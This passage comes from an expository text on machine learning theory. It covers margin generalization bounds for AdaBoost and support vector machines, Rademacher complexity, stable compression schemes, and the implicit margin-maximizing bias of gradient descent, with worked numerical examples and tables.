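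Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, settled the corresponding question for AdaBoost itself, with a proof idea that came from exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. If the base classifiers come from a class of VC dimension d and always have an edge of at least r, AdaBoost's worst-case error is, up to constants,

d ln(nr²/d) / (nr²) + ln(1/δ)/n.

The upper bound relies on AdaBoost giving every training example a margin of at least about r/4 after enough rounds. The matching lower bound comes from earlier work and covers a wide range of d, r and n.

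Other boosting algorithms can avoid the factor ln(nr²/d). According to *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025), a majority vote among three large-margin classifiers achieves the best possible expected error. A single large-margin classifier therefore does not, in the worst case, reach the lowest error achievable with the same data.

These results concern worst cases, and real data can behave differently. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020) found that a bound based on the k-th smallest margin did not account for the performance of modern gradient boosting, a family of methods that grew out of AdaBoost, but that a more refined margin bound did.

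### A margin nobody asked for

AdaBoost's formula for α does not mention the margin. It comes from minimising the total exponential loss of the vote, which is the sum of e^(−y f(x)) over the training examples. Here f is the vote before its coefficients are rescaled. The weight that AdaBoost gives an example is that example's share of the total loss. Adding a base classifier with weighted error ε and coefficient a multiplies the total by

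(1 − ε)e^(−a) + εe^a.

The slope of this factor at a = 0 is minus the edge, so the classifier with the largest edge lowers the loss fastest. The factor is smallest at a = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is AdaBoost's α. So if the base learner always returns the classifier with the largest edge, AdaBoost is coordinate descent, a method that minimises a function by changing one variable at a time.

With small steps, this method also finds the largest ℓ1 margin. Suppose each round adds a small fixed amount s, instead of α, to a coefficient. Let u be a vote whose coefficients add up to 1 and whose smallest margin, ρ, is as large as possible. As in Novikoff's proof, u appears only in the analysis.

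Whatever the example weights are, the weighted average of u's margins is at least ρ. That average is also an average of the edges of u's members, so at least one of them has an edge of ρ or more. Each step then multiplies the loss by at most e^(−sρ + s²/2). The loss starts at n, so after k steps it is at most

n e^(−ks(ρ − s/2)).

No single example can have a loss above the total, so every example has a score y f(x) of at least ks(ρ − s/2) − ln n. The coefficients add up to ks, and dividing by this sum gives

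smallest margin ≥ ρ − s/2 − ln n/(ks).

As k grows, the last term goes to zero, and a smaller s brings the limit closer to ρ. For example, 50,000 steps guarantee a margin of at least 0.18 when ρ = 0.2, s = 0.02 and there are 10,000 examples. *Boosting with early stopping* (2005) contains a result of this kind.

AdaBoost's full steps do not always lead to the largest margin. *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting* (2013) showed that multiplying each step by a small constant is enough to get close to it. Practitioners already used this technique, called shrinkage, because it worked well in gradient boosting.

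This was an early case of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to pick certain solutions among those that fit the data, even though the objective does not specify them. The type of step the algorithm takes determines which margin grows. Coordinate descent changes one coefficient at a time by a step of size s, so the ℓ1 norm measures how far it has moved, and it favours the ℓ1 margin. Gradient descent changes all the weights together and favours the Euclidean margin.

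The bias does not by itself explain low test error. With small steps and enough rounds, AdaBoost approaches the same smallest margin that arc-gv aims for, but arc-gv usually did worse than AdaBoost on new data.

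## How tight a margin bound can be, 1999 to 2025

Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor's 1999 high-probability bound is much weaker than the leave-one-out bound on the average error. Part of the difference came from loose proofs, which later work tightened. Another part is unavoidable, because the 1999 bound covers every separator with margin γ, including badly chosen ones.

### Fitting coin tosses

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, derived what is now the standard margin bound, improving on a similar one by Koltchinskii and Panchenko. They measured the capacity of a class of functions by how well it can fit random labels. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ, toss a fair coin for each one to get signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the average, over tosses and samples, of the largest value that any function f in the class gives to

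(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n.

A class of classifiers that can produce every labelling of every sample has complexity 1, the maximum for outputs of +1 and −1. A class with only one function has complexity 0.

For linear functions with w of length 1, the expression is w·(σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ)/n. It is largest when w points along the signed sum, and then equals the sum's length divided by n. As in the proof for the fat-shattering dimension, the cross terms average to zero, so the average squared length of the sum is at most nR². The complexity is therefore at most R/√n, in any number of dimensions.

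The same calculation works with the root-mean-square length of the inputs in place of R, so a few very long inputs loosen the bound only a little. If one input in 100 has length 10 and the rest have length 1, R is 10 but the root-mean-square length is only 1.4.

### The uniform bound

The number of errors jumps as w changes, so the proof replaces it with the ramp loss r(u), which is 1 for scores u up to 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at u = γ, and stays at 0 after that. Every error has a ramp loss of 1, so the error rate on new data is at most the expected ramp loss. Every training example with a margin above γ has a ramp loss of 0, so the average ramp loss on the training set is at most the margin loss. The remaining step is to bound G, the largest gap, over all w of length 1, between the expected ramp loss and its average on the training set.

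1. Draw a second sample of n examples. The expected ramp loss is the mean of the average loss on this sample, so the mean of G is at most the mean of the largest difference between the two samples' averages.
2. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples does not change the probabilities, so a coin toss can decide each swap. This multiplies the i-th difference by σᵢ.
3. Splitting the differences into two sums, one for each sample, shows that the mean of G is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses.
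4. That complexity is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the scores. To see this, fix every toss except one, and let a(w) be the sum of the other terms. Averaging over the remaining toss gives half the largest value of a(w) + a(v) + r(w·z) − r(v·z) over pairs w and v. The slope of the ramp is never steeper than 1/γ, so the difference of the last two terms is at most |w·z − v·z|/γ. Since w and v can trade places, dropping the absolute value does not change the maximum. The result is the same average with (w·z)/γ in place of r(w·z). Repeating this for every example removes the ramp.
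5. The mean of G is therefore at most 2R/(γ√n). Changing one training example changes G by at most 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality then says that G exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at most δ.

Together, these steps show that with probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length 1 satisfies

error ≤ margin loss at γ + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

This bound requires the margin γ to be fixed in advance, but repeating the argument for γ = R/2, R/4, R/8 and so on removes this condition and loosens the bound only slightly. With R/γ = 10, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound adds 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 percentage points to the margin loss. The main term in Bartlett and Mendelson's theorem is twice as large because their definition uses the absolute value of the sum.

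The method also improves the bound for boosting. A weighted average of functions can't fit the coin tosses better than the best function in it, so a class of votes has the same Rademacher complexity as its base classifiers. For a finite set H of base classifiers, this complexity is at most √(2 ln|H|/n). With a million base classifiers, 10,000 examples and a vote margin of 0.5, the new bound adds 23 percentage points, while the 1998 bound adds 35.

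### Paying less when few examples fall short

The term R/(γ√n) stays the same even if every training example has a margin above γ. This makes the bound looser than it needs to be, because rare events fluctuate less than common ones. In a poll of 10,000 people, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points for an opinion that half the population holds, but 0.01 points for one that 1 person in 10,000 holds. A sharper bound should therefore have a term that shrinks with the margin loss.

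Let M be the margin loss at γ, and let A now stand for R²/(γ²n), which is 0.01 in the example. Ignoring constants and the terms for δ, the 2002 bound is M + √A. For separable data, the 1999 bound is A ln²n, which is smaller than √A once n is large enough.

In 2003 David McAllester found a bound that covers both situations, using a PAC-Bayes argument, which analyses a random classifier centred on w. The bound adds terms of order √(MA ln n) and A ln n to M. But it also contains √((ln n + ln(e/δ))/n), which remains when M is zero. For separable data, the bound therefore still shrinks only at roughly the 1/√n rate unless the margin is very small.

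Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, removed this term. Up to constants, their bound is

M + √(M(A ln n + ln(1/δ)/n)) + A ln n + ln(1/δ)/n.

Larsen and Schalburg then replaced both factors of ln n with smaller ones. Their 2025 theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length 1 and every γ between R/√n and R satisfy

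error ≤ M + c( √(M(A ln(e/M) + ln(e/δ)/n)) + A ln(e/A) + ln(e/δ)/n ),

where c is a constant. M is what the training set shows directly. The square root allows for the chance that M is too low, and it vanishes when no example falls short. The term A ln(e/A) remains even then, and covers separators that fit the training set by luck. The terms with δ are the price of confidence, and they are small unless δ is tiny.

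The table shows how many percentage points each of the five bounds adds to M when R/γ = 10 and δ = 0.01. Every unspecified constant is set to 1, so only the rough sizes and trends are meaningful.

| Year of the bound | M = 0, n = 10,000 | M = 5%, n = 10,000 | M = 0, n = 1,000,000 | M = 5%, n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | 85 | 92 | 1.9 | 14 |
| 2002 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
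| 2003 | 13 | 20 | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 9.3 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 2025 | 5.7 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Improving the rate from √A to A ln(e/A) reduces the number of examples needed by more than removing the logarithm does. Ignoring constants and δ, a guarantee of 1% takes a million examples at the rate √A, about 76,000 at A ln(e/A), and 10,000 at A.

### Why the logarithm stays

Grønlund and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that a guarantee for every large-margin separator must include the logarithm. In their construction, every input has the label +1 and two non-zero coordinates, one shared with all the other inputs and one of its own, both equal to R/√2.

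If R = 1, γ = 0.1 and there are 2,600 such inputs, all equally likely, a training set of 10,000 examples will miss about 55 of them on average. Let w have 0.1414 in the shared coordinate, −0.1429 in each of the coordinates that belong to 48 of the missing inputs, and 0 elsewhere. This w has length 1 and scores 0.1 on every training example, so its margin is 0.1. It scores about −0.001 on each of the 48, so its error is 48/2,600, or 1.8%, while A is 1%.

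With a million examples, A drops to 0.01%. The same construction with 130,000 inputs has an error of 0.037%, so the ratio of the error to A has doubled, and it keeps growing like ln n.

For data with some shortfalls, similar inputs work, but w is wrong on those that appear least often in the training set, so the margin loss underestimates the error. In both cases the lower bound has the same form as the 2025 upper bound, so no bound that uses only R/γ, n, M and δ can be better by more than a constant factor. Larsen and Schalburg acknowledge that their improvement over the 2020 bound may seem small. Its main value is that it settles how tight such a bound can be, up to that constant.

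### Projecting and rounding

Both recent upper bounds replace the infinitely many vectors w with a finite list, much as the 1998 proof for boosting replaced a large vote with a small sample of voters. With R = 1, the 2020 proof works as follows:

1. Multiply w and every input by the same random matrix, which maps them to k dimensions. With independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/k, the matrix changes a given score by more than γ/4 with probability at most about e^(−γ²k/c).
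2. Round each coordinate of the projected w up or down at random to a multiple of 1/√k, so that its average is unchanged. This step also rarely changes a score by more than γ/4.
3. The rounded vector almost always lies on a grid with at most e^(ck) points. For all of these at once, the error at margin γ/2 on new data is close to its value on the training set, with a gap of about √(Mk/n) + k/n.
4. Choose k of order ln n/γ², so that projection and rounding change fewer than one score in n by more than γ/2. Inserting this k into the gap gives the terms with A ln n.

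The constants in this proof are large. For R/γ = 10 and 10,000 examples, k is about 221,000. The resulting limit on the error falls below 100% only after about 20 million examples.

Larsen and Schalburg use a smaller k, of order ln(e/M)/γ². Projection and rounding then change too many scores for the old proof to work, but this happens on both the training set and new data, and the two effects largely cancel. After a small adjustment that gives every input the same length, the probability that a score changes too much depends only on the original score, because the distribution of a Gaussian matrix is the same in every direction. This probability varies slowly with the score, so the argument that removed the ramp also shows that its averages on the training set and on new data differ by at most order √(MA), which is small enough for the bound.

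### Bounds for a single algorithm

A support vector machine would not find the bad separator in the example with 2,600 inputs. The maximum-margin w is a sum of training inputs with non-negative weights, so its shared coordinate is positive and it classifies all 2,600 inputs correctly. Its margin is above 0.7. A bound for the maximum-margin algorithm alone might therefore avoid the logarithm.

The leave-one-out bound avoids the logarithm, but only on average. If the average error is at most 1%, the probability of an error above 10% is at most one in ten. For a guarantee with 99% confidence, the same reasoning shows only that the error is at most 100%, which is useless. In their 1974 book, Vapnik and Chervonenkis left open whether a high-probability version of their bound in terms of the dimension needs the logarithm.

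Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, proved that it does not. Their proof applies to any learner whose final classifier depends on only k training examples and stays the same when any of the others are removed. Such a learner is a stable compression scheme. Suppose k is 100 and there are 10,000 examples:

1. Divide the examples into 200 blocks of 50. The 100 examples that matter lie in at most 100 of the blocks.
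2. Train on 100 blocks that include all of these examples. Because of stability, the classifier is the same as before. The other 5,000 examples played no part in this training, and the classifier gets them all right.
3. For any fixed choice of blocks, a classifier with an error rate above ε passes this test with probability at most e^(−5,000ε). There are fewer than 4¹⁰⁰ ways to choose the blocks, so the probability that any of them produces such a classifier is below 4¹⁰⁰e^(−5,000ε).

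Setting this equal to δ = 0.01 gives ε = 2.9%. In general, the bound is

error ≤ 2(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

with n replaced by n − 2k to allow for blocks of unequal size. Older proofs considered every possible choice of 100 examples out of 10,000, which is about e⁵⁵⁷ choices instead of e¹³⁹, and this is where their logarithm came from.

In d dimensions, at most d support vectors are needed to determine the maximum-margin w, or d + 1 with a free threshold. The error of this separator is therefore at most of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n, and no learner can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The classical guarantee for an arbitrary perfect separator has an extra logarithm. Maximising the margin thus has a provable advantage here, although the bound does not contain the margin. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) instead studies a guarantee for all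 hyperplanes, including perfect separators with arbitrarily small margins.

Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, used the same method to get bounds that do contain the margin. For a perceptron that cycles through its training set until it makes no more mistakes, only the examples that caused corrections matter. If there were k corrections, then with probability at least 1 − δ

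error ≤ 2(k ln 4 + ln((k+1)(k+2)/δ)) / (n − 2k).

By Novikoff's theorem, the number of corrections k is at most R²/γ². With R/γ = 10, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error is at most 3.1%. If the perceptron made only 40 corrections, the bound falls to 1.4%. The bound holds with high probability and is of order R²/(γ²n), without the logarithm.

Hanneke and Kontorovich state the same rate for the maximum-margin classifier, but their proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that at most R²/γ² training examples change the maximum-margin w when removed individually. A counterexample has 1,000 inputs, half of them positive. The first coordinate of each input is its label, and each input also has 0.1 in a coordinate of its own. R²/γ² is then 1.01, but removing any one of the 1,000 examples changes w. The leave-one-out proof shows instead that the classifier gets at most R²/γ² examples wrong when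 they are left out, and in this data set it gets none wrong.

The theorem may still be true, but for the maximum-margin classifier the block argument only proves a bound in which k is the number of support vectors needed to reproduce w, and that number can be much larger than R²/γ². The leave-one-out bound proves the rate R²/(γ²n) on average. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) analyses the maximum-margin classifier without probabilities, by comparing its solution on part of a data set with its solution on the whole.

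In the worst case, no learner can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. Grønlund and colleagues proved this with perpendicular inputs, like those the adversary uses to force mistakes on the perceptron. For example, 100 of these inputs, with labels chosen by coin toss, give R/γ = 10. One input appears about 99% of the time, and each of the other 99 has probability 1/10,000. A training set of 10,000 examples misses each rare input with probability 0.37, and the learner can then only guess its label. The average error of any learner is therefore at least 99 × 0.0001 × 0.37 × ½, or about 0.18%, while the leave-one-out bound for the same R/γ and n is 1%.

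### A smaller bound is not a smaller error

For separable data with fixed R, n and δ, the uniform bounds for M = 0 all fall as γ grows, so the maximum-margin classifier has the lowest bound of any separator. This result does not carry over exactly to bounds that allow shortfalls. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) shows that minimising such a bound over w and γ leads to a problem close to the support vector machine's, but the solutions can differ.

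A classifier can also have the lowest upper bound on error without having the lowest error. Suppose the first coordinate of each input equals its label, while the second is three times the label for 99% of inputs and minus three times the label for the rest. With 50 training examples, there is a 61% chance that all of them come from the 99%. Multiplying each training input by its label then gives (1, 3), so the maximum-margin classifier points in that direction, with margin 3.2. It misclassifies the other 1% of inputs. The separator (1, 0) has a margin of only 1 but never makes an error.

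R²/γ² is 1 for the first separator and 10 for the second, so the bounds rank them in the wrong order. This can happen even though the bounds are tight, because tightness only means that some distribution comes close to the bound, and a particular data set may come from a different one.

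## Gradient descent and the maximum margin in linear models, 2017 and 2018

AdaBoost's large margins come from how it takes steps, not from its objective. In 2017 Soudry and his co-authors proved a similar result for gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. By then, an experiment with random labels had led researchers to look for such effects of the training algorithm.

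### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table gives accuracies for training without explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

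| Network | Weights | Real labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% / 50.5% | 99.3% / 10.6% |

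With random labels, test accuracy can't be better than chance, which is 10%, but the training accuracy was surprising. A class of classifiers that can fit any random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, so a uniform bound for the whole class guarantees nothing. The architecture, the number of images and the training procedure were the same for real and random labels, so none of them alone can explain why the networks generalised with real labels. Explicit regularisation made only a modest difference. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%.

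Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment counts against the idea that training can reach only a small, simple part of the class. If training could reach only simple classifiers, it would leave many errors on random labels, but in the experiment it left almost none.

The margin is still a possible explanation because it depends on the labels. For linear classifiers, random labels rarely allow a large margin when there are many examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists margins among the quantities that an informative bound could use, along with norms, compression and the bias of the training algorithm. But a bound based on the margin helps only if training finds a classifier with a large margin.

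Zhang and colleagues pointed to a simpler case, a linear model with at least as many weights as examples. Many weight vectors can fit the labels exactly, but gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to the shortest of them. Each update is a combination of training inputs, so the weight vector never gains a component perpendicular to all of them. This argument does not apply to the logistic loss, which no finite weight vector minimises on separable data.

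### A penalty that shrinks to zero

Researchers already knew of a link between the logistic loss and the maximum margin, but it involved an explicit penalty. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, studied the weight vector that minimises

total loss + λ‖w‖²

on separable data as λ shrinks to zero. As the penalty weakens, w grows without limit, and they proved that its direction approaches the maximum-margin one.

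The main step for the exponential loss compares two separators of length 1, u and v, with margins p and q, where p is larger. When both are scaled to length c, the total loss of cu over n examples is at most ne^(−cp), while the total loss of cv is at least e^(−cq), the loss on its worst example. The vector with the larger margin therefore has the lower loss once c exceeds ln n/(p − q).

On the two-point data set, the maximum-margin direction is (0, 1). A vector of length 0.5 has a slightly lower loss along (1, 2) than along (0, 1), 1.208 compared with 1.213. At length 5, the loss along (1, 2) is 0.107, about eight times the loss along (0, 1).

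The proof requires the loss to fall fast enough that, for any ε between 0 and 1, the ratio of the loss at (1 − ε)u to the loss at u goes to infinity as the score u grows. The exponential and logistic losses meet this condition. A loss that falls like 1/u does not, because the ratio stays at 1/(1 − ε). With such a loss, the best direction does not depend on the length of w. For the two points, that direction is about (0.095, 0.995), which has a margin of 0.90 instead of 1.

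Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) showed in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* that boosting approximately follows the corresponding path for the ℓ1 norm. In the paper on loss functions, they wrote that statistical intuition favours keeping some penalty, which means stopping before the end of the path, and cited Breiman's experiments in support.

### Gradient descent without a penalty

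Gradient descent moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the exponential loss, each step adds

η(e^(−w·z₁)z₁ + … + e^(−w·zₙ)zₙ)

to w, where η is the step size. Like the perceptron, gradient descent adds signed examples to w, but it adds all of them at every step and gives more weight to those with low scores. It never stops, because the weights never reach zero.

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers separable data, smooth losses with an exponential tail and small enough steps. After t steps,

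w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the hard-margin solution, the shortest vector that scores at least 1 on every signed example. For almost all data sets the residual ρ(t) stays bounded, and for the rest it grows at most like ln ln t. The first term eventually dominates, so the direction of w approaches that of ŵ. The starting point and the step size affect only the residual. The authors also proved a version for more than two classes.

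The loss can approach zero only if every score goes to infinity. Small differences in margin then become large differences in weight in the gradient. If the closest example has a score of 10 and another has 20, the closest gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight. As w grows, the examples closest to the hyperplane contribute nearly all of each step. In the limit, the direction of w is a combination of these examples with non-negative coefficients, as the KKT conditions require for the maximum-margin solution.

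The logarithm comes from matching the growth of w to the size of the steps. If w is ŵ ln t plus a constant vector ρ, a support vector z has a score of ln t + ρ·z, so its weight is e^(−ρ·z)/t. The term ŵ ln t grows at the rate ŵ/t. With η = 1, the steps match this rate if e^(−ρ·z) equals each support vector's weight α in the hard-margin solution. An example with a score of 3 under ŵ has a weight that falls like 1/t³, so its contributions add up to a finite amount and don't affect the final direction.

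### A proof in the style of Novikoff

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof that the margin converges for the exponential loss. The argument is simplest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The flow starts from w = 0, L is the total loss, and G is the length of its gradient.

1. The weights e^(−w·z) add up to L. Dividing the negative gradient by L therefore gives a weighted average of the signed examples, which lies in their convex hull. The hull is at distance γ from the origin, so G is at least γL.
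2. Under gradient flow, L falls at the rate G². Hence −ln L rises at the rate G²/L, which is at least γG.
3. The vector w moves at speed G, so −ln L rises at least γ times as fast as w moves. It starts at −ln n, so it is always at least γ‖w‖ − ln n.
4. No single example can have a loss above the total, so every score is at least −ln L.

Every score is therefore at least γ‖w‖ − ln n, and dividing by the length of w gives

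margin ≥ γ − ln n / ‖w‖.

Finally, we show that w grows without limit. By the first step, L falls at a rate of at least γ²L², so L is at most 1/(γ²t). The lowest score is therefore at least ln(γ²t). No score exceeds R‖w‖, so the length of w is at least ln(γ²t)/R.

Novikoff compared two estimates of the length of w, one of which used the best separator. The argument for gradient descent compares the logarithm of the loss with the distance w has travelled, and it uses the convex hull to introduce the best margin. The bound for boosting with small steps has the same form, with the ℓ1 norm in place of the Euclidean norm.

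### Gradient flow on the two points

On the two-point data set, the signed examples are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Writing w = (a, b), gradient flow on the exponential loss follows the equations

rate of a = e^(−b)(2e^(−2a) − e^a),

rate of b = e^(−b)(e^(−2a) + e^a).

At the start both examples have the same weight, so w moves along (1, 2), the direction in which the perceptron stopped. The second example then has the lower score and gains influence. The first coordinate settles where 2e^(−2a) = e^a, which is at a = (ln 2)/3 = 0.231. From then on e^b grows at a steady rate of 1.89, so

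w(t) ≈ (0.231, ln t + 0.637).

The total loss equals the rate at which b increases, which is about 1/t. The two examples contribute one third and two thirds of this loss, matching their weights in the hard-margin solution.

| Time t | w | Total loss | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | (0.231, 5.24) | 10⁻² | 0.955 |
| 10,000 | (0.231, 9.85) | 10⁻⁴ | 0.976 |
| 1,000,000 | (0.231, 14.45) | 10⁻⁶ | 0.984 |
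| 10¹² | (0.231, 28.27) | 10⁻¹² | 0.992 |

The horizontal error stays at 0.231 but becomes small relative to the vertical coordinate, which grows logarithmically. The margin does not reach 0.99 until about t = 6.4 billion, or 0.999 until about t = 10¹⁰⁰.

### How slow the convergence is

Soudry and colleagues derived general rates from their theorem. The loss falls like 1/t, while the gap between the margin and its maximum falls like 1/ln t. The distance between the normalised w and the maximum-margin direction also falls like 1/ln t for almost all data sets. Getting close to the maximum margin can therefore require an exponentially small loss.

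In the exceptional data sets, an example lies exactly at the margin but has zero weight in the hard-margin solution. One such data set has signed examples at (0, 1) and (1, 1). The solution is (0, 1), so both examples score 1, but the second has zero weight. Under gradient flow, the second coordinate of w grows like ln t and the first like ln ln t. At t = 1,000,000, w is still about 10 degrees from its final direction, compared with less than one degree on the original two points.

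The rate of convergence also depends on the number of examples, n. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, proved that for constant steps on the exponential loss, the direction converges at the rate ln n/ln t, and that this is the best possible rate in both n and t. The margin bound above has a similar form. Since w eventually has a length of about ln t/γ, the bound guarantees a margin of roughly γ(1 − ln n/ln t). With 10,000 examples, it guarantees 90% of the maximum margin only when t is around 10⁴⁰. Convergence on actual data sets can be much faster, but we can conclude little from the guarantee alone about a training run of ordinary length.

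### Falling error and rising loss

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set) without explicit regularisation, and used their theorem to interpret the results.

| Epoch | Length of last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
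| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The network was not trained on the validation images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its average loss on them more than doubled. Many practitioners would have taken the rising loss as a sign of overfitting and stopped training.

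Validation error and validation loss can move in opposite directions because the error depends only on the direction of w, while the loss also depends on its length. Suppose w has length 10 and 10 of 100 validation examples lie 0.1 on the wrong side of a linear boundary. Each of the ten has a score of −1 and a logistic loss of 1.31, so together they add 0.13 to the average loss. Suppose w later has length 40 and only eight examples are wrong, still at a distance of 0.1. Each now has a score of −4 and a loss of 4.02, so together they add 0.32 to the average loss, although the error has fallen from 10% to 8%.

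In general, if the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows like ln t. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the validation error, not the loss, to decide when to stop training.

The run is weaker evidence that a growing margin lowers the error, because most of the improvement came before the network had fitted its training set. From epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, the validation error fell by only 0.2 percentage points. In addition, the theorem covers only linear classifiers, whereas training adjusted all of this network's layers at once.

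### What the theorem requires

The theorem applies only to separable data. When the data are not separable, the logistic loss usually has a minimum at finite weights, and gradient descent with small steps converges to it. Separability is a mild requirement for a linear model with more weights than examples, but a stronger one when examples are plentiful.

The tail of the loss matters for gradient descent much as it did for the shrinking penalty. Nacson and colleagues extended the result to many losses that fall faster than every power of 1/u, with extra assumptions about how w and the gradient converge. They also showed that polynomial tails can lead to other directions, because the influence of distant examples never becomes negligible. The hinge loss fails because it reaches zero. On the two points, gradient descent starting at w = (1, 2) never moves, because both scores are already at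 least 1, so the margin stays at 0.447.

With a fixed step size, gradient descent converges at a rate of 1/ln t on losses with an exponential tail, and no faster on any other loss that Nacson and colleagues analysed. They suggested that this might help explain why practitioners prefer exponential tails.

Training an intercept b changes which margin gradient descent increases. When b is the weight of a constant input of 1, the hard-margin problem has an extra penalty of b². On the two-point data set, the solution without this penalty is w = (0.4, 0.8) with b = −0.6, and both points are 1.118 from the boundary. Gradient descent approaches w = (0.143, 0.929) with b = −0.214, which reduces the distance to 1.064.

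*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the result to an intercept with its own learning rate, which has the same effect as changing the constant 1. A constant of 10 corresponds to a learning rate 100 times as high and reduces the penalty to b²/100. On the two points, the distance is then 1.118 to three decimal places. The intercept's learning rate can therefore change the final classifier.

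### Larger steps and faster schemes

The original theorem requires small steps. For logistic regression, a later proof from 2023 established convergence to the maximum-margin direction with any constant step size, according to *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (Musat and Boumal, 2026). With large steps, the loss may rise and fall for a while before it declines steadily.

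Large steps can reduce the loss quickly without producing a large margin. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) proved faster rates for the loss in two dimensions. Musat and Boumal then showed, in any dimension and for any number of classes, that gradient descent can reach an arbitrarily small loss in a fixed number of steps if the steps are large enough. Their proof uses the fact that, as the step size goes to infinity, gradient descent becomes a version of the perceptron that corrects all its mistakes at once.

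The two-point data set shows that such a loss is a poor guide to the margin. One step of size 100 on the average logistic loss takes w from zero to (25, 50). The loss is then about 7 × 10⁻¹², but the margin is 0.447, the same as the perceptron's. The gradient is so small that further steps barely change the direction of w.

Normalised gradient descent raises the margin faster by dividing the gradient by the loss, which compensates for the shrinking gradient. In the limit of infinitely small steps, w follows the same path as before but at a different speed. On the two points, the second coordinate then grows by 1 per unit of time instead of logarithmically. The margin reaches 0.998 at time 100, and it reaches 0.999 at time 231 instead of time 10¹⁰⁰.

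Nacson and colleagues proved that normalised steps proportional to 1/√t close the gap to the maximum margin at the rate ln t/√t. Ji and Telgarsky improved this to 1/t with larger steps. In *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021), Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky reached ln t/t² by adding a form of momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) gives an even faster method, which repeatedly rescales the weights. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) still lists 1/ln t, 1/t and ln t/t² as the rates for plain, normalised and accelerated gradient descent. It also notes that the optimiser Adam can favour a different margin.

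Nacson and colleagues also tried normalised steps on deep networks, which their theorem does not cover. On handwritten digits, a two-layer network had a test error of 1.4% with normalised gradient descent and 1.9% with ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer network had errors of 6.9% and 9.9% respectively. On the digits, the normalised method also reduced the training loss much further, so a larger margin is not the only possible reason for the lower error. On CIFAR-10, standard training with small random batches, momentum and a penalty on large weights had an error of only 4.5%.

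## Margin maximisation in deep networks, 2019 to 2025

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers classifiers with a single layer of weights. A deep network multiplies the weights of several layers together, so its output is not linear in those weights, and finding the largest margin is no longer a convex problem. Since 2019, researchers have proved that gradient descent still raises a suitably defined margin in many deep networks, but have also shown that this margin does not always reach its largest possible value.

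### Homogeneous networks

Most of these results concern networks of ReLU units, which turn an input s into max(0, s). A two-layer ReLU network with k hidden units computes

Φ(θ; x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + v_k max(0, w_k·x),

where θ is the list of all the weights in both layers. Doubling θ doubles each w·x and each v, so it makes the output four times as large. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying θ by any positive number c multiplies the output by c^L. For fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, L is the number of layers. Bias terms break this rule in every layer except the first. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break it too.

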